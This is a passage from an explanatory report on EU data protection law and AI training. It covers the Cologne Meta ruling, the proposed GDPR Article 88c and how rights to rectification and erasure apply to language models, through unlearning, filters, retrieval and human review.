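The court examined the case only summarily, in interim proceedings, so its decision does not bind other courts, and the Court of Justice has yet to decide the matter. The reasoning is most persuasive for Meta's own active users, who received a notice and had time to act on it. It is less persuasive for someone who has no account but appears in a friend's holiday post. Hansen's doubt about the opt-out is strongest in this situation, because that person has to find out about the processing and then ask for removal.

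Hamburg's authority, which is responsible for Meta within Germany, had opened an urgency procedure aimed at a temporary ban for German users. It dropped the procedure a few days after the judgment. The Irish authority, which leads on Meta, had already decided not to stop the training, and Hamburg's authority no longer thought a separate German measure was appropriate. In August the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig, in Hansen's own state, rejected a similar application by the Dutch foundation SOMI for lack of urgency, so it did not have to rule on the legal basis. Hansen does not appear to have commented publicly on the Cologne judgment.

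### Should the GDPR name AI training?

The European Commission wants to settle the question by legislation. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 included a new Article 88c, which would expressly allow controllers to base the development and operation of AI on legitimate interests unless the interests of the data subjects prevail. The Commission also proposed safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

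The law firm Noerr welcomed the idea in principle, arguing in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that the article would reduce legal uncertainty and the need to rely on consent, which it calls barely workable in practice. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, invited delegations to comment on the article separately from the changes to the AI Act.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in February with Joint Opinion 2/2026. They objected strongly to other parts of the package, above all the new definition of personal data, but were prepared to accept the AI provision if lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). In Opinion 28/2024, the board had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis.

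The member states were at first more critical than the data protection authorities. Their draft of 15 April rejected Article 88c and, according to Noerr, moved its substance to a recital, which can guide interpretation but creates no rule. In the negotiating position they adopted on 21 October 2026, they restored the provision as Article 88bis. However, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data, though they added rules on pseudonymised data.

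KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article from a German AI news site, explains that the balancing of interests would remain, because the new article refers to the provision that contains it. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data could be present in training data only incidentally. A company that finds any would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

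The privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, reads the text very differently. Its *AI* (2026) calls the provision "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use almost any personal data, including decades-old chats and posts, as long as they do so in the context of AI. It also dismisses the safeguards because the duties the Council refers to apply anyway.

On the first point, noyb probably goes too far. The balancing test still applies when a provision refers to legitimate interests, and a court could find that a particular developer fails it. But an express provision would make it harder for an authority to dispute that AI training is a legitimate interest at all, and developers would also cite it when arguing about the balance. On the safeguards, noyb has the better case. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas the Council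 refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, which requires people to give reasons and has exceptions. Hansen questioned the practical value of that form of opt-out in 2023.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. Both may be right. Germany could have rejected the package without opposing its article on AI, because the German objections that Rudl and KIberblick report concern the lack of an impact assessment, the cookie rules and the protection of trade secrets.

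None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that positions in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Until the three institutions agree, developers have to justify their training under the existing Article 6.

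## Can people have what an AI says about them corrected or erased?

Whether people can use their GDPR rights against an AI system depends on where the data are. A company can correct a document or delete a stored answer in minutes, but nobody can open a language model, find the spot that holds someone's birthday and overwrite it. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) acknowledges that putting these rights into practice inside AI models, especially language models, is still a largely unsolved problem.

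### Accuracy and generated text

Under the accuracy principle in Article 5, controllers must keep personal data up to date where necessary and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Whether data is accurate depends on the purpose it is used for. For example, a tenant's old address is inaccurate if it is used to send her mail today, but accurate in a record of where she used to live.

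On a slide about ChatGPT in her 2023 keynote in Oslo, Hansen wrote that large language models are not a knowledge base and are "unreliable by design" for many of the purposes under discussion. The purpose matters because a made-up detail does little harm to someone who wants ideas for a birthday speech, but it misleads someone who wants to know the date of the birthday.

A provider cannot avoid the accuracy principle by arguing that a chatbot is not a knowledge base, so nobody should take its answers for facts and a wrong birthday is not inaccurate data. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force ruled out this defence in its report of May 2024. It acknowledged that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to supply correct facts. But users are likely to believe what ChatGPT tells them about people, so OpenAI has to warn them that answers may be biased or invented, and the warning alone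 does not satisfy the principle.

The DSK had taken a similar position on warnings in its guide less than three weeks earlier. By July 2024, Digitalakademie@bw (2024) was presenting both texts in training slides on data accuracy. Neither text sets a tolerable error rate, so controllers still have to decide what "every reasonable step" means for a system that will always make some mistakes.

### One wrong birthday

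Suppose the letting agency in Kiel asks its chatbot about an applicant, Jana Petersen, who sits on a town council. The chatbot gives her birth date as May 1961, but she was born in 1972. The agency uses the wrong date for a credit check, gets the record of another Jana Petersen who has unpaid debts, and rejects the applicant.

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers, which would also have suppressed other information about the person.

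Petersen can use the rights of access, rectification, erasure and objection. Access includes getting a copy of the data, and rectification includes completing incomplete data. Erasure requires a ground, such as that the processing was unlawful or that its purpose has lapsed. There are exceptions to erasure, including one for freedom of expression. A controller normally has one month to respond.

The table shows what each right would involve. Its entries on rectification and erasure follow the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung* (2025), which the authorities wrote mainly for manufacturers and developers.

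| Right | Training data | Model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Search the collected text for her and give her a copy of the data | Find out whether the parameters contain her date of birth, although they have no index | Give her the stored answers about her |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correct a wrong date in the text | Retrain or fine-tune the model | Correct the date before using the answer, and stop the system from repeating the error |
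| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete the data about her | Train a new model without them, or prove that they are gone from the old one | Delete stored answers |
| Objection (Article 21) | Leave her out of future training, unless compelling grounds prevail | As for erasure, if the objection succeeds after training | Stop processing her data in answers, unless compelling grounds prevail |

The model column applies only if the model contains personal data. In Hamburg's 2024 view it would be empty, because people have rights only over a system's input and output. This matters less for Petersen's birthday, because the model may have guessed 1961 without any training text giving that year. The DSK generally assumes that a model contains a piece of information if the information appeared both in the training data and in an output, and a guess meets only the second condition. The developer would then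 have no false passage to delete, and removing every text about Petersen might make the next guess worse. The useful remedy is to correct the output, which Hamburg would also ask for.

The two positions have different consequences when the information is true. Suppose the chatbot gives out Petersen's former home address from an old web page. She could demand only that the system stop giving it out, on Hamburg's reading. The DSK says that if she has a right to erasure, the developer must also remove the address from the model.

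Even a correction to the output is hard to verify. The ULD's IT laboratory explains in the report on 2024 that asking a language model the same question five times will generally produce five different answers. Usually only the wording differs, but sometimes the content does too. Providers may also give paying customers a better model than other users. When demand is high, they may switch to a weaker model or reduce the amount of text it can take into account, without any visible change on the user's screen. If a provider tests Petersen's name once and gets the right date, that is therefore weak evidence that the error has been corrected. Petersen, in turn, may be unable to reproduce the answer she complained about.

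Answers also vary with a setting called temperature, which determines how often the model picks a less likely word. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but they can still be wrong. If the model assigns the highest probability to 1961, the wrong year, lowering the temperature makes it repeat that mistake more often.

### Opt-outs, removal, unlearning and filters

Hansen went through four possible remedies in Oslo and put a question mark after each.

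Her first was the opt-out flag. Website operators can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone, and some sites mark pictures with a "noai" tag. The slide does not explain her doubts, but one clear weakness is that the operator of a site sets the flag, and the people named on its pages have no say. A flag also comes too late for text that a developer has already copied. The DSK has since required developers to respect such signals by not collecting data from websites that clearly object to its use in training sets. If developers have to inform people about the collection, they must also give those people enough time to exercise their rights before training starts.

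Under "removal", Hansen noted "Effects unclear" and linked to an online request form. People can use the form to ask for removal, but the provider may have no way of carrying out the request.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Hansen added "(research!)" to the heading on unlearning. The DSK now accepts unlearning as an alternative to a new model, but only if the developer proves that it worked. It must no longer be possible to tell from the model that the data were in its training set.

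Research gives reason to doubt that current methods pass this demanding test. In a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined models after unlearning. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter with only four bits, a common way to run them on cheaper hardware. These unlearning methods change the parameters so little that the rounding involved in compression can undo the change. A developer's original model could therefore pass a test while a compressed copy still gives out Petersen's address.

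The DSK does not accept technical difficulty as a complete excuse. It wants developers to prefer models that they can retrain quickly, provided these perform well enough. With some simpler models, such as support vector machines, developers may even be able to find and remove one person's data directly. Where the risk to people is high, developers may have to use methods that are still at the research stage. If those are not enough, the balance of interests can weigh against operating the system at all. Authorities seem unlikely to shut down a popular chatbot over one address, but the argument for a shutdown is stronger if a model gives out many people's medical histories.

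Hansen's fourth remedy was filters. Her slides link to a public list of obscene words, but names are harder to filter than swear words because people share them. A filter that blocks Petersen's name also blocks answers about everyone else who has it. In its 2024 guide, the Datenschutzkonferenz held that filtering generally does not count as erasure, since the data may remain available in the model, but it still sees filters as a way to protect people from particular outputs. The 2025 guidance requires such measures as an interim solution until the developer has erased the data.

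Hansen's next slide covered a 2013 judgment about Google's autocomplete function. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google must prevent search suggestions that violate someone's personality rights once it knows about them. The GDPR did not yet exist, but the court's solution would suit the case of Petersen's birthday quite well. She would report the false statement, and the company would have to stop it, whatever the cause.

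Erasure is also harder because AI applications can recreate a deleted link to a person by combining other data. The 2024 guide therefore requires controllers to make sure that nobody can restore the link. The ULD warns in its report on 2025 that AI has made re-identifying people much easier. AI systems can partly reconstruct pixelated faces and distorted voices, well enough to make the person recognisable. They can also find patterns that connect supposedly anonymous records to people. Deleting Petersen's name but not the rest of her biography would therefore achieve little.

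### Answers from documents

Organisations can avoid some of these problems by not relying on the model for facts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, so that ideally the model contributes only the language. For the search, software splits the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the question into numbers in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

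The letting agency could connect its chatbot to its tenant files in this way. If a file contained the wrong date of birth, the agency could correct it, and the next search would find the right date. It could also show a tenant the entries about her or delete one. None of this would require changing the model. In the DSK's view, people can generally exercise their rights over the documents, the search database, prompts and answers.

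The model keeps whatever it learned in training, however. If a tenant's file contradicts what the model picked up elsewhere, the model may ignore the file. The authorities suggest a standing instruction to answer only from the documents, but they do not claim that this always works. A slide in the ULD's *RAG-Systeme* (2025) describes the benefit as "at best" fewer hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models produce. There is also a new risk that the model will combine the agency's data about a tenant with what it has retained about her from the web, and the answer may not show this.

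Many chatbots now search the web instead of a fixed set of files, and they might well find the right date on Petersen's official council page. But the DSK requires controllers to check whether outside sources are suitable and correct, and finds that web searches regularly fail this requirement. In its press release, the DSK still described data subjects' rights across the whole system as a challenge.

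The ULD worked on both 2025 guidance papers. It reports that it pressed for data subjects' rights in the paper on retrieval and has recommended the paper for developers in several consultations.

### Leaving the decision to a person

Rectification comes after the mistake, when Petersen may already have lost the flat. One of Hansen's Oslo slides contrasts "Immediate effects" with "too-late remedies". The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore requires controllers to check answers about people before processing those answers further. A correct answer can also lead to unlawful processing, for instance if a system recommends men for a job because the company hired men in the past.

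Under Article 22, only humans may make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from a few exceptions such as explicit consent. According to the guide, an employer breaks this rule if an AI system evaluates all applications for a job and sends out the interview invitations by itself. An employee who reviews the results must have real freedom to decide otherwise, so just clicking "approve" is not enough. Neither a lack of staff nor time pressure justifies adopting results unchecked. Public authorities may issue fully automated decisions only if a law expressly permits it and leaves them no discretion.

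In her slides on "blind" automated decisions, Hansen pointed to a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that was then before the Court of Justice. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score. A company that sells AI rankings of tenants could fall under the same rule, even though a landlord signs the rejection.

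The DSK suggests technical ways to keep human review from becoming a formality. A system can hold a case until someone has looked at it, make that person wait a minimum time before confirming the result, or show how uncertain an answer is. The ULD adds that whoever checks the output needs time and expertise, and should verify facts against sources.

The DSK requires that when an AI system supports decisions that significantly affect people, the parts of its output that matter for the decision must be reproducible. This is very hard for language models to achieve, and the ULD's laboratory found that generative AI is usually the wrong tool where reproducibility counts. Together, these statements amount to strong advice against using a chatbot to rank Petersen and the other applicants, although the agency could still use it to draft the letter.

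### Who can make the correction?

Petersen first has to work out whom to ask, because the agency is responsible for its prompt and its use of the output, while the developer is usually responsible for the training. The agency can correct its file and repeat the credit check the same afternoon, but it cannot retrain the model and may not know whether the provider can. If the provider is the agency's processor, it has to help the agency respond to her request. The DSK also tells buyers to make sure providers give them the information they need for transparency and risk assessment, but a letting agency has little power to insist on this with a global cloud company.

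In an unsigned chapter of its report on 2025, the ULD blames a design flaw in the GDPR, the omission of manufacturers. They have no duties under the regulation unless they are also controllers or processors. Under Recital 78, they should only be encouraged to build products that let customers comply. Lawmakers had hoped that the market would lead manufacturers to do so, but in the ULD's judgment it has not. Even customers who ask precise questions struggle to get the information they need.

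The ULD wants the GDPR to impose duties on manufacturers and providers, as two newer EU laws do. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, obliges manufacturers of digital products to build in security, document how they did so and give users instructions, including how to remove their data safely. The AI Act imposes design and documentation duties on providers. Comparable duties in the GDPR would let customers assume that they can use a product lawfully. Customers would also receive, in a standard form, much of the information they need for their own records and risk assessments.

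The ULD responds to concerns about cost by saying that manufacturers already subject to the Cyber Resilience Act would have little extra documentation to produce. This is less convincing for chatbots, because that act generally does not cover services that run purely in the cloud. A more serious objection is that lawfulness depends on how the customer uses the product. The same language model may be acceptable for drafting letters and unlawful for ranking tenants, and its manufacturer cannot foresee every use. Customers might also mistake the manufacturer's assurance for permission and stop checking whether their own use is lawful. The ULD's proposal partly meets this objection, because the customer would remain responsible and the manufacturer would only have to supply a product that someone *can* use lawfully.

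For language models, the proposal would probably do more to inform a provider's customers than to get personal data corrected. Developers that train on personal data are already controllers for the training, and a new duty would not give them a working unlearning method. But a provider that had to document how it handles erasure requests would find it harder to hide that it cannot remove anyone's data from its model, and the agency would know this before signing the contract.

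The DSK has called for such duties for years. In their joint modernisation agenda, Germany's federal and state governments now promise to press at EU level for the GDPR to make manufacturers and providers of standard products responsible, with the same two laws as the model. This was still a political demand when the ULD published its report in April 2026. The ULD planned to raise it in the Commission's digital fitness check, but changing the GDPR would require the Commission to propose legislation.
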